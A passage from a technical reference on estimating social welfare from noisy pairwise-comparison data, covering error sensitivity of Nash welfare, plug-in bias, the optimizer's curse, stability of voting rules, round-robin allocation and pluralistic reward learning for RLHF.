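whatever the weights. For ten people and an error of 0.1, about 300 observations each are enough for 95% confidence.

Subtracting utilities from a ceiling converts them into losses, but the choice of ceiling can change the ranking. With p = 2 and a ceiling of 4, the malfare is 1.73 for A and 1.5 for B, so B is better. With a ceiling of 10, it is 7.14 for A and 7.5 for B, so A is better. Cousins shows that as the ceiling rises, the ranking approaches the ranking by average utility. Malfare suits data that are losses to begin with, such as a system's error rates for different groups. For fitted utilities, it is a different ethical rule from Nash welfare rather than a more stable version of it.

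*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) shows that maximising welfare takes only polynomially more data than minimising malfare, except when p or someone's weight is close to 0, where the amount of data needed can be exponential. The instability comes partly from an ethical commitment that Nash welfare should be zero if any one person's utility is zero. Applying the rule therefore requires distinguishing someone who gets nothing from someone who gets almost nothing, which is hard to do with data.

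An algorithm that learns by trial and error also improves more slowly when success is measured by Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's utilities. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks an option and observes everyone's utility from that option only. When success is measured by the product of the N people's utilities, as in earlier work, the learner's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds. With Nash welfare it shrinks like 1/T^(1/N), and no algorithm can improve on that rate. For ten people, halving the shortfall takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with Nash welfare, but four times as many with the product. The product and the geometric mean rank fixed options identically, so the difference comes entirely from how they measure small mistakes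 near zero.

### Errors measured as ratios

Measuring errors as ratios gives a different result. Suppose every fitted utility is within a factor e^η of the true one, so that η = 0.1 means an error of at most about 10%. Then the plug-in estimate of any power mean is within the same factor of the true welfare. This follows from two properties of power means given at the start of this reference.

1. Each fitted utility is at most e^η times the true one. Welfare rises with each person's utility, so the plug-in estimate is at most the welfare of the profile in which everyone has e^η times their true utility.
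2. Multiplying every utility by a number multiplies welfare by that number, so the welfare of that profile is e^η times the true welfare.

The same argument with e^−η gives the lower limit. It works for every p, including 0 and minus infinity, and for any weights.

For Nash welfare, a given percentage error also has the same effect whichever person's utility it is in. A 3% error in one person's utility for A changes the score by 1%, whether that utility is 4 or 1. Person 3's sensitivity is larger in the table only because an absolute error of 0.1 is 10% of a utility of 1 but 2.5% of a utility of 4.

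If every logit score in the BTL model is within η of its true value, then every Luce score, which is the exponential of a logit score, is within a factor of e^η of its true value. The same bound holds for every power mean of the Luce scores. Analysts who treat the logit scores themselves as utilities have no such bound, because the fit limits only the absolute error, and a utility close to zero can then be wrong by any factor.

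Even where the guarantee applies, it may be too weak to rank the options. Two options are certain to be in the right order only if their estimated scores differ by a factor of more than e^(2η). A's true Nash welfare is 0.8% higher than B's, so the utilities would have to be accurate to within about 0.4%. A's lead on the average is 20%, so accuracy to within about 9% would be enough.

### How often the group's choice is wrong

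These are worst cases. To find out how often the ranking goes wrong in practice, suppose each of the three people answers 20 questions per pair. Suppose also that their utilities have the same units and that we know B is worth exactly 2.5 to everyone, so there are no unknown offsets. A person's estimated utility for A is then 2.5 plus their fitted gap between A and B.

1. By the effective-resistance method, the variance of this gap is 0.27 for persons 1 and 3 and 0.23 for person 2.
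2. To first order, the error in A's score is the sum of the people's errors, each multiplied by the sensitivity. The errors are independent, so their variances add up after we multiply each by the square of the sensitivity:

   average: (0.27 + 0.23 + 0.27) / 9 = 0.086

   Nash welfare: 0.84² × 0.27 + 0.21² × (0.27 + 0.23) = 0.21

3. The standard errors are the square roots, 0.29 and 0.46. The ranking is wrong when the error in A's score cancels its true lead over B. The lead is 1.71 standard errors for the average but only 0.04 for Nash welfare.

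| Welfare function | True lead | Standard error of the lead | Chance of ranking A and B wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A by 0.50 | 0.29 | 4% |
| Nash welfare | A by 0.02 | 0.46 | 48% |
| Minimum | B by 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.2% |

With Nash welfare, the chance of a mistake is 48%, almost the same as if we chose by tossing a coin. Person 3 alone accounts for 90% of the variance. To reduce the chance of a mistake to 5%, we would have to ask each person about 29,000 questions per pair, compared with 19 for the average. The first-order calculation is rough here, because person 3's fitted utility for A has about a 3% chance of being negative, and Nash welfare isn't defined for negative utilities. Allowing for the curvature of the function raises the chance of a mistake to about 50%.

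Most of the difference between 4% and 48% is due to the near-tie, though. If A's lead under Nash welfare were also 0.5, the chance of a mistake would be 14%, which is still over three times the 4% for the average because Nash welfare is more sensitive to person 3. The minimum depends entirely on person 3 and has the largest standard error of the three welfare functions, but errors almost never reverse its ranking because B's lead is so large.

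Mistakes in a near-tie also lose little welfare, as measured by the rule itself. Choosing B when A is better loses 0.02 under Nash welfare and 0.5 under the average. Multiplying by the chance of a mistake gives an expected loss of about 0.01 for Nash welfare and 0.02 for the average. The 48% chance of a mistake under Nash welfare is therefore acceptable for an analyst who only has to choose an option, but too high for one who has to defend the statement that A is fairer than B.

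### Whose answers are worth more

Since people's errors matter unequally, asking everyone the same number of questions can be wasteful. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, gives the example of two groups with expected utilities of 1 and 10. If we care about the minimum, there is no point in estimating the second group's utility more precisely than to within 9. More generally, if person i has given mᵢ answers and the margin of error is εᵢ, one more answer narrows the uncertainty about the group's score by roughly

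(εᵢ / 2mᵢ) × wᵢ (uᵢ/M)^(p−1).

The first factor is how much the extra answer reduces the person's own margin of error, and the second is the sensitivity formula again. (Cousins derives it for malfare, but it carries over to welfare.)

For A's Nash welfare, the best way to divide 180 questions is to put about 120 to person 3 and about 30 to each of the other two. This reduces the standard error from 0.46 to 0.37. For the average, an equal split is almost ideal. Choosing the best split for Nash welfare requires a rough idea of who is badly off before we start, and that depends on the option. Person 1 is the worst off under C, so a survey that mostly questions person 3 would measure C's Nash welfare badly.

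### Why plug-in estimates come out too low

The plug-in estimate of welfare is usually biased, even if each fitted utility is right on average. Power means with p below 1 are concave, so overestimating someone's utility raises estimated welfare by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. For example, Nash welfare is 2.88 if person 3's fitted utility for A is 1.5, and 2 if it is 0.5. These average 2.44, below the true value of 2.52.

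For small errors, the bias in Nash welfare is approximately

−(M/2) × Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)(σᵢ/uᵢ)²,

where σᵢ is the standard error of person i's utility. With 20 answers per pair, A's score is too low by about 0.085 on average, over four times its true lead over B. Almost all of this comes from person 3. An option therefore looks worse if its worst-off person has given few answers, even if that person is no worse off than we think.

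*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes a related problem in fitting one prediction rule for two groups. It shows that, with limited data, the errors can fall more heavily on one group, as if the planner had chosen different welfare weights.

The minimum has the opposite weakness. Its bias is greatest when people are equally well off, so it underrates equal distributions even though it is meant to favour them. B's three true utilities are all 2.5. If they were also estimated, each with a standard error of 0.5, the lowest estimate would be 0.85 standard errors too low on average, and B's minimum would come out at about 2.07. With ten people it would be about 1.73. A's minimum would have almost no bias, because person 3 is so far below the others that the lowest estimate is nearly always theirs.

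Cousins notes in the 2022 paper that no estimator of welfare is unbiased in general. We can reduce the bias by estimating it from the formula and adding it back, which works well if the standard errors are small compared with the utilities. Cousins proposes reporting a range instead. We subtract each person's margin of error from their utility (stopping at zero) and calculate welfare, then add the margins to the original utilities and calculate it again. If all the margins hold, the true welfare lies between the two results. For example, if one group's utility is 4 ± 1 and another's is 9 ± 8, the minimum is between 1 and 5, although the larger margin of error is 8.

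Ranges of this kind are safe but wide, because they allow for everyone's errors being in the same direction. If the fitted utilities for A were exactly right, the 95% range would be 0 to 3.9 for Nash welfare and 1.9 to 4.2 for the average. An ordinary confidence interval for the average, which allows independent errors to cancel, would be 2.4 to 3.6.

### What a larger group does to the errors

Independent errors cancel as the group grows. If we survey 300 people instead of three, with 100 like each person in the example, the standard error of the average falls from 0.29 to 0.03, and we would almost never misrank A and B.

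Surveying more people also lowers the standard error of Nash welfare, from 0.46 to 0.05, but its bias grows from 0.085 to about 0.13, because each person's weight is now tiny and the factor 1 − wᵢ is close to 1. Since the bias is far larger than A's lead of 0.02, the smaller standard error makes the wrong ranking more likely, and Nash welfare would rank B first in about 99 surveys out of 100. About three of the 100 people like person 3 would also have negative fitted utilities for A, and replacing these with small positive numbers would lower A's score further.

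Asking each person more questions reduces the bias, which is inversely proportional to the number of answers per person. About 130 questions per pair are needed to bring the bias below A's lead. A survey for estimating Nash welfare should therefore favour more answers per person, whereas for the average it makes little difference whether we question more people or ask the same people more questions.

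Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, examines a similar trade-off for policies that maximise average welfare. In a trial of cash transfers in rural India, other entrepreneurs ranked each recipient's business skill, and the rankings helped to predict who would benefit. The trial used five rankers per entrepreneur. Opocher estimates that, with a limited budget, it would have been better to use two and include more entrepreneurs.

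Errors that people share don't cancel under any welfare function. If the questionnaire describes A too favourably and this adds 0.3 to everyone's fitted gap, the average is 0.3 too high for three people or three million. A wrong choice model can have the same effect, as can a hierarchical model with an inaccurate group mean. Partly shared errors set a limit on accuracy. If the errors of any two people have a correlation r, the variance of the average is

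σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error for 300 people is 0.16 instead of 0.03, about the same as for ten people with independent errors. The usual formulas assume that this correlation is zero, and we can't estimate it from a single survey in which everyone answered the same questions. Randomly varying the wording and order of presentation between people would show how much of the error comes from the questionnaire.

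### The option that looks best

Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces another bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option's true value is lower on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let c be the option we choose and b the one that is truly best.

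1. We overrate c by its estimate minus its true value. This is at least c's estimate minus b's true value, because b is truly at least as good as c.
2. That in turn is at least b's estimate minus b's true value, because we chose c for having the highest estimate.
3. The last difference is zero on average, because b's estimate is unbiased. The amount by which we overrate c is therefore zero or more on average.

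If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the option with the highest estimate is overrated by 0.85 standard errors on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. The overrating shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised their figures after a reader found a mistake. When the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the corrected figure is 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22. When they are two standard errors apart, it is 0.21, up from 0.05.

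In the running example, where only A's score is uncertain, we would overrate the chosen option by about 0.03 under the average and, to first order, by 0.18 under Nash welfare. The downward bias of the plug-in estimate offsets part of the overrating under Nash welfare, but we can't rely on them to cancel, because the overrating depends on how many options we compare and the downward bias depends on how well we have measured the worst-off.

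Shared errors are less harmful here. If an error raises the estimates of all the options equally, it doesn't change which one we choose. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and we then choose an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option is overestimated only half the time, and the bias disappears.

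Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the options' values and rank the options by their posterior means. If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean creates no further bias, because the posterior means already take the estimates into account. With normal distributions, this is the shrinkage formula applied to options instead of people. Shrinkage can change the ranking if some options are measured more precisely than others. Suppose the scores of possible options have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An option with an estimate of 3.0 and a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 2.63, while one with an estimate of 2.8 and a standard error of 0.1 shrinks only to 2.77 and so ranks higher.

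Ben-Haim objects that we may not know where to get the prior. With hundreds of options, as at the food charity, we can get one from the spread of the estimates. If there are only three, the prior is largely a guess, so it is more honest to report how often the ranking would change under other reasonable priors.

If a welfare function is concave, shrinking each person's utilities before putting them into the formula gives a score that is too high on average, as happened with A's Nash welfare in the earlier shrinkage example. We should instead draw many sets of utilities from the posterior distribution, calculate the welfare of each set, and average the results.

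## Voting and allocation with estimated preferences

A group can also decide without calculating a welfare score. It can turn each person's fitted utilities into a ranking and hold a vote, or divide a set of items by letting people take turns picking. Changing a person's offset or unit doesn't change their ranking, so these procedures avoid most of the problems of putting people's utilities on a common scale, though sampling error can still change the result.

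In the running example, persons 1 and 2 rank A over B over C, and person 3 ranks them in reverse. Majority votes put A first, then B, then C. *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, produces the same order, with 4 points for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. With 20 questions per pair, the chance that the fitted rankings put B above A is well under 1%, compared with 4% for the average and 48% for Nash welfare. A vote depends only on the direction of each person's preference, and 60 answers are nearly always enough to show who prefers A to B. But the result would be the same if persons 1 and 2 had only slight preferences and A were a disaster for person 3.

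### A model of wrong rankings

With hundreds of options and few answers per person, many predicted rankings will be wrong. Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules would still give the same result as a vote on the true rankings. They assume that each voter's predicted ranking follows a *Mallows distribution* around that voter's own true ranking. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

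φ^(number of pairs in the wrong order),

where φ is between 0 and 1, and a higher φ means more errors. If φ is 0.5, we predict person 3's ranking of the three options correctly 38% of the time and exactly backwards 5% of the time.

Two options next to each other in the true ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ). It would be simple to set this equal to the measured accuracy of the predictions, about 90% by the paper's figure, which gives a φ of 0.11. But the model would then almost never misorder options 30 places apart, which is too optimistic. Kahng and colleagues instead suppose that the accuracy β describes comparisons between a voter's first choice and their κ-th choice, which leads to

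β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

With β = 0.9 and κ = 10, φ is 0.71, and the model orders neighbouring options correctly only 58% of the time. Nobody knows the right κ, so the theorems have to hold for any value of κ.

The Mallows model does not account for how strongly a voter prefers one option to the next. With 20 questions per pair, a BTL fit puts person 2's B and C in the wrong order about one time in ten but almost never misorders A and B, because the gap between A and B is three times as wide. The Mallows model gives both pairs the same chance of error. It also gives all voters the same φ, although the food charity's models predicted some participants' answers much better than others'.

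### Why Borda count is stable

The main theorem concerns two options whose average Borda scores on the true rankings differ by at least 2s points. For any c between 0 and 1, if s is at least a constant times κ log κ, the vote on the predicted rankings puts the two options in the wrong order with probability at most cⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The constant depends only on β and c.

1. In one voter's predicted ranking, the chance that an option moves at least s places in a given direction is at most φˢ/(1 − φ).
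2. For an option's average score to fall by s, the voters' errors must add up to ns places. Errors in different voters' rankings are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities and add up all the ways of dividing the ns places among the voters. The total is at most

   [2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) × φˢ/(1 − φ)]ⁿ.

3. The two options can swap only if the better one's average falls by at least s or the other's rises by at least s. The chance of a swap is therefore at most twice this amount.

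The bracket falls below 1 once s is large enough, and from then on each extra voter makes a mistake less likely. But the required gap can be very large. With 100 voters, 40 options and predictions that are right for 90% of all pairs (a φ of about 0.69), the bound gives no useful information until the average scores differ by about 31 points out of a possible 39.

Simulations give a better idea of what happens with smaller gaps. Kahng and colleagues simulated 100 voters and 40 options, with φ from 0.1 to 0.9. In one version, all the voters' true rankings varied around a single common order. In the other two, 30% or 50% of the voters had rankings that varied around the reverse order. With a single common order and φ of 0.3 or less, Borda count never misordered a pair. At higher values of φ it misordered some pairs, but errors quickly became less frequent as the gap in true scores widened. The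 pattern was similar in all three versions.

The perfect results are less impressive than they sound, because the same φ controls both the prediction errors and the disagreement between voters. At a φ of 0.3, voters mostly agree and the predictions are accurate. The 90% accuracy in the example above implies a φ above 0.6, and the 83% average that Lee and colleagues measured would imply about 0.8.

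### How a majority can disappear

Many well-known voting rules, including the Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze methods, return the ranking given by pairwise majority votes whenever those votes contain no cycles. Kahng and colleagues prove that no such rule is stable in the way that Borda count is. For any φ and any number of options above two, there are true rankings with large majorities for which the predicted vote, given enough voters, almost certainly reverses the order of two options.

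One version of their construction has 100 voters, ten options and a φ of 0.5. Sixty voters rank X first, followed by Y1 to Y9 in order. The other 40 rank Y1 to Y9 in the same order but put X last. X beats every other option by 60 votes to 40.

1. For each of the 60, X is only one place above Y1, so the prediction reverses them with probability φ/(1 + φ), or one third. About 20 of these voters appear to prefer Y1.
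2. For each of the 40, X is nine places below Y1. The prediction reverses them less than 1% of the time, so almost none of these voters appear to prefer X.
3. The predicted vote is therefore about 60 to 40 for Y1. X keeps its majority in fewer than one in 200 predicted elections, and with more voters the chance is even smaller.

The errors don't cancel out, because they reverse some of the majority's slight preferences but leave the minority's strong preferences intact. Adding voters therefore makes the wrong result more certain.

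Borda count puts Y1 well above X on both the true and the predicted rankings, because it counts how many places apart the options are. On the true rankings, Y1 averages 8.4 points and X averages 5.4. Borda count is consistent here, but even with perfect predictions it ties X for fourth place with Y4, although X is the first choice of 60% of the voters. People who think a majority's favourite should win will therefore not see this consistency as an advantage.

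*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) compares the rules on random votes instead of a specially constructed case. Each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, and some votes are then replaced with new random rankings. The table gives the estimated chance that the replacement changes the winner.

| Voting rule | 3 options, 1% of votes replaced | 3 options, 10% replaced | 4 options, 1% replaced | 4 options, 10% replaced |
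|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices only) | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Borda count does only slightly better than Kemeny, so the failure of majority rules in the constructed example is not typical of random votes. Heilman conjectures that Borda count is the most stable rule for large elections among those that give every option an equal chance, give no voter much influence, and never elect an option that would lose to each of the others head to head. The condition about influence is necessary because the most stable rule of all is to let one voter decide. Stability can therefore help us choose only among rules that are already acceptable on other grounds.

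The food charity's system uses Borda count, partly because it is easy to explain. Users can see an organisation's average position in the predicted rankings of donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. The stakeholders chose how much weight each group gets.

### Errors that voters share

The second step of the Borda proof multiplies probabilities across voters, so it fails if the predictions for different voters tend to be wrong in the same way. This is likely when the same method produces all the predictions. For example, a linear model can mispredict how medium-sized organisations rank for every voter who prefers them.

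Suppose one option is truly two places above another on average, and the error in the difference for a single voter has a standard deviation of five places. With 100 voters and independent errors, the standard error of the average is 0.5, and the vote misorders the options about three times in 100,000. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 1.65 and the chance of misordering the options is 11%. With 10,000 voters, that chance is still 10%. Beyond a few dozen voters, improving the model or varying the questions would be better than adding people.

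### Voting when preferences form cycles

Some people's choices form a cycle, so no ranking describes them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a voting rule that uses choice frequencies directly. For each pair of options, the rule subtracts each party's probability of choosing the second from its probability of choosing the first, then averages these margins over the parties. It then finds a *von Neumann winner*, a lottery over the options whose expected margin against every alternative is at least zero. If everyone chooses x over y 75% of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x, the winner is a lottery that gives each option an equal chance.

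In the running example, the average probability of choosing A is 61% against B and 63% against C, so A wins outright. A would still win if person 3 answered with perfect consistency, because one person's margin cannot exceed 1. But when we averaged logit scores, C overtook A once person 3 was 5/3 times as consistent as the others. The drawback of averaging probabilities is that each pair needs a separate estimate, and the margin of error for a pair depends on whoever has answered the fewest questions about it.

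### Dividing items by taking turns

Dang and colleagues study a group that has to divide m items among n people. A person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items, and each item is worth between 0 and b. We know each value only to within ε. A person's *envy* of someone else is their true value for the other person's bundle minus their true value for their own.

The procedure is *Round-Robin*. People take turns in a fixed order, and at each turn the next person gets the remaining item with their highest estimated value. Nobody's envy of anyone else can then exceed

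2ε⌈m/n⌉ + b,

where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up, the most items anyone gets. To see why, take any two people, Ann and Bob.

1. Each time Ann picks, she gets an item that she rates at least as highly as Bob's next pick. So if we remove Bob's first item, Ann doesn't envy him according to her estimated values.
2. Each estimate is wrong by at most ε, and neither bundle has more than ⌈m/n⌉ items. In the worst case, the estimates overrate all of Ann's items and underrate all of Bob's, which adds at most 2ε⌈m/n⌉ to her envy.
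3. Bob's first item is worth at most b to Ann, so putting it back adds at most b.

No deterministic method can guarantee envy below 2εm/n. Suppose all the estimates are equal. Whatever division the method chooses, the two largest bundles together contain at least 2m/n items. The owner of the smaller one could, consistent with the estimates, value each of their own items at ε below its estimate and each item in the other bundle at ε above. Their envy would then be at least 2εm/n. Round-Robin's guarantee is therefore the best possible for a deterministic method, apart from rounding and the extra b.

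### Why the offset doesn't matter here

A BTL fit leaves each person's offset unknown, which can matter when people get different numbers of items. Suppose Ana values four items at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Her centred scores would be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If she gets only the best item and Ben gets the other three, her share is worth 3 more than his by the centred scores. By her true values, her share is worth 4 and his is worth 6.

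If both people get two items, an error in the offset adds the same amount to both bundles, so it cancels. Round-Robin may leave one person with one more item than another, but the proof of the upper bound first removes an item from the envied bundle. That bundle then has no more items than the envious person's own, so adding back a positive offset can't increase the envy.

Dang and colleagues use the BTL error bound from earlier as ε. With high probability, the envy is then at most

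C × √(m log m / (n² q K)) + b,

where C is a constant, q is the probability of including each pair in the survey and K is the number of questions per included pair. The paper's end-to-end statement leaves out the b, but we have to keep it. If two people both value three items at 1, one of them gets two items and the other gets one. The envy is 1 even when we know the values exactly, and asking more questions will not remove it.

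The first term does shrink with more questions. To keep it constant, the number of questions per person has to grow in proportion to m³ log m / n². Going from 10 items to 100 takes about 20 times as many questions per person if the number of people grows so that each still gets two items, and about 2,000 times as many if the number of people stays the same.

The bound covers the worst case, so it is much larger than the likely effect of errors. Suppose two people divide ten items and each value has an independent standard error of 0.25. If we allow for errors of up to 0.5, the bound adds 5 to the possible envy. The standard error of the difference in value between two bundles fixed in advance is only 0.79. Round-Robin will do somewhat worse than this, because people tend to pick items whose values the fit has overestimated.

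Shared errors are less of a problem here than in a vote, because Ann's envy depends only on errors in her own values. The bound therefore holds even if everyone's errors are identical. It also doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because Ann judges both bundles on her own scale.

The BTL application assumes that choice consistency is known, because it puts unscaled differences in value into the logistic function. With values between 0 and 1, nobody would then choose their favourite item over their least favourite more than about 73% of the time. If someone's consistency is λ instead, their fitted values are their true values multiplied by λ. They still pick the same items, so the allocation doesn't change, but we can no longer say how much envy it leaves in units of value.

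Dang and colleagues get better results when the true values are random. Suppose everyone's values come independently from the same continuous distribution, and so do the errors. With enough items per person, giving each item to the person with the highest estimated value then leaves no envy with high probability, because people tend to get the items they truly value more. Unlike Round-Robin, this method compares values between people, so an error in one person's offset could give them far too many items.

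### Learning several reward functions and maximising welfare

Researchers who train language models face a similar problem when users disagree. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and researchers fit a utility function, called a *reward*, to those comparisons. They then train a *policy*, a way of responding to prompts, to achieve a high reward. Several recent papers fit a separate reward for each person or group, then maximise a welfare function of those rewards.

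The most direct results come from Zhong and colleagues, who use a two-step procedure. In their setting, each of M parties makes N comparisons and answers according to the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. A party's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and its weights are a mixture of r patterns shared by all parties.

1. Fit all the parties' rewards together, so that everyone's answers help to identify the shared patterns. With probability 1 − δ, the typical error in any party's utility gaps, over the pairs it compared, is at most

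   C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / N).

2. Consider all the rewards within this margin of error, calculate each policy's welfare under the least favourable of them, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

The welfare lost relative to the best policy is at most the same expression multiplied by a number that measures how well the comparisons cover what the best policy would do. This bound holds whether welfare is measured by the average, Nash welfare or the minimum. No method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than √(r/N), so adding parties can't replace answers from each one.

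These guarantees hold only if we know which party gave each answer, the parties differ enough to reveal all the shared patterns, the questions vary in every feature, and people answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under procedures like this one. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a charge that depends on what people report, designed so that honesty is their best strategy.

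In a simulation with 24 parties, 24 features and three shared patterns, the joint method lost less Nash welfare than separate fits at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. It also beat a single reward fitted to everyone's answers. The test favours the joint method because the simulated parties had exactly the structure it assumes. The advantage over separate fits does not follow from the bound. Ignoring constants, its terms for the shared patterns add up to about 38, while a separate fit would have 24 in their place.

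Zhong and colleagues conclude that the welfare function mainly determines the social goal, not how hard the rewards are to learn. That is true of the first step, but the equal bounds don't mean errors affect the three functions equally, because the bound ignores the cancelling of errors between parties, which is the main statistical advantage of the average. If parties give different numbers of answers, N is the smallest number. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that a minority's reward can be extremely inaccurate when the minority has given few answers, which is especially serious when the goal is to maximise the minimum. It too proposes learning shared features from the whole population.

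Nash welfare gets the same rate as the average because the method adds a constant to everyone's reward, which is assumed to be large enough to keep every value well above zero. Nash welfare is most sensitive to errors near zero. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that changing this constant may change the best policy, as it did when we added 2 or 10 to everyone's centred scores in the running example. As the constant grows, the Nash ranking approaches the ranking by average utility, so an analyst who picks a large constant for safety also gives less priority to the badly off.

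Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, fix the offset by assuming a known reference policy whose expected reward is the same known number on every objective. Their method covers all power means with p ≤ 1. It defines a target set of reward combinations with high enough welfare, then repeatedly moves towards the nearest point in that set. Each move only requires maximising a weighted sum, which is much easier than maximising the power mean directly.

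Choosing the policy whose lowest plausible welfare is highest protects against options that look good only because of estimation error, but it also favours options whose welfare we know more precisely. In the previous section's example, the lower end of A's 95% range was 0 for Nash welfare and 1.9 for average welfare. Both are below B's known score of 2.5, so this rule chooses B on either measure, even though A is better on both.

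These methods also apply the welfare function to each party's average reward over all prompts, which can change what counts as fair. Suppose our three people face the same choice twice and the policy picks A once and C once. Their average utilities are 2.5, 3 and 2.5, with a product of 18.75, compared with 16 for always choosing A and 15.6 for always choosing B. Taking turns is best under Nash welfare, even though somebody gets their worst option each time. Taking turns also makes the calculation less sensitive to errors, because nobody's average is close to zero. In a one-off decision, such as where to build a hospital, people can't be compensated in this way.

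Zhong and colleagues use the same logistic function for every party, so a party that answers more consistently appears to have stronger preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers often give each annotator a separate consistency parameter, but that a single number can be too restrictive, because someone may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. If all annotators share one reward function, we can estimate these parameters by checking how often each person's choices depart from it. This doesn't work when their reward functions differ, because each person's choices reveal only consistency multiplied by utility.

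## What pooled answers reveal when individuals cannot be estimated

To use the methods in the previous section, researchers need to know which person or group gave each answer. Data sets for training language models often lack this information. Many contain only one or two comparisons per person, without names, so researchers can't fit anyone's utilities separately. They usually fit one BTL model to all the answers, as if a single person had given them.

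Suppose a large population has equal numbers of people like persons 1, 2 and 3, and each person answers one question. A beats B 61% of the time, A beats C 63% of the time, and B beats C 54% of the time. The pooled fit puts A 0.41 above B and B 0.14 above C, while the true average gaps are 0.5 and 0.17. The estimated gaps are about a fifth too small, but the ranking matches the ranking by average utility, even though we cannot estimate any individual's utilities. In other populations, the two rankings can differ.

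### The pooled fit is a Borda count

A BTL fit to pooled answers ranks options by their Borda scores, as does a fit to one person's answers, provided the survey includes every pair equally often and there are many answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof and traces the key equation back to Zermelo.

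1. At the best fit, each option's observed wins equal its expected wins. Dividing by the number of questions about option a turns the observed wins into a's Borda score. The expected wins become the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(a) − θ(b))) over the other options b.
2. Add a comparison of a with itself to both sides, counted as half a win. This doesn't change the order of the Borda scores, and the average now covers the same options for every a.
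3. The right-hand side is now f(θ(a)), where f(t) is the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − θ(b))) over all the options. Since f is the same for every option and always rises with t, a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

The proof assumes that each option's score can be set independently of the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that if scores must be weighted sums of features, a model fitted to pooled answers can rank one option below another even though everyone prefers the first.

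If people answer without noise, each person adds to an option's Borda score the share of options they like less, regardless of how much less they like them. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high family incomes, so information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to them, but it is very valuable to those who qualify. If 80% of users prefer any other response, the grant information wins only 20% of its comparisons, and the pooled fit gives it a low score however much it helps the other 20%.

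The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and equally spread for each option, and if their distribution meets a mild condition. The equal-spread condition fails here because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other topics. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also works well despite errors in predicted rankings.

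### Why average utility is not identified

Populations with different average utilities can give exactly the same pooled answers, so using a different rule to combine those answers can't solve the problem. Here are three populations choosing between options X and Y.

| Population | X beats Y | Higher average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | Neither |
| One third prefer X by 3 logits, two thirds prefer Y by 0.98 | 50% | X, by 0.35 |
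| One third prefer Y by 3 logits, two thirds prefer X by 0.98 | 50% | Y, by 0.35 |

The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap between two options widens. A gap of 3 is about three times as wide as a gap of 0.98, but it moves the choice probability only twice as far from 50%. In pooled answers, people with the larger gap are therefore cancelled out by twice as many people with the smaller gap who prefer the other option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that every link function except a straight line has this problem, even with only two options and unlimited answers.

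If we asked everyone the same question twice and kept each person's answers together, we would learn that people disagree, but not whether X or Y has the higher average. If the answers are independent, 70% of people in both the second and third populations would repeat their answer, compared with 50% of indifferent people. If we asked three times, we would also learn which option has the higher average, because 30% of the second population would choose X every time, compared with 26% of the third. Response times could also help.

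### How much welfare this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the rule chooses. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same choice consistency λ, so λ is the widest possible gap in logits. If each person gives one answer and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

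D = (λ/2) × (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ).

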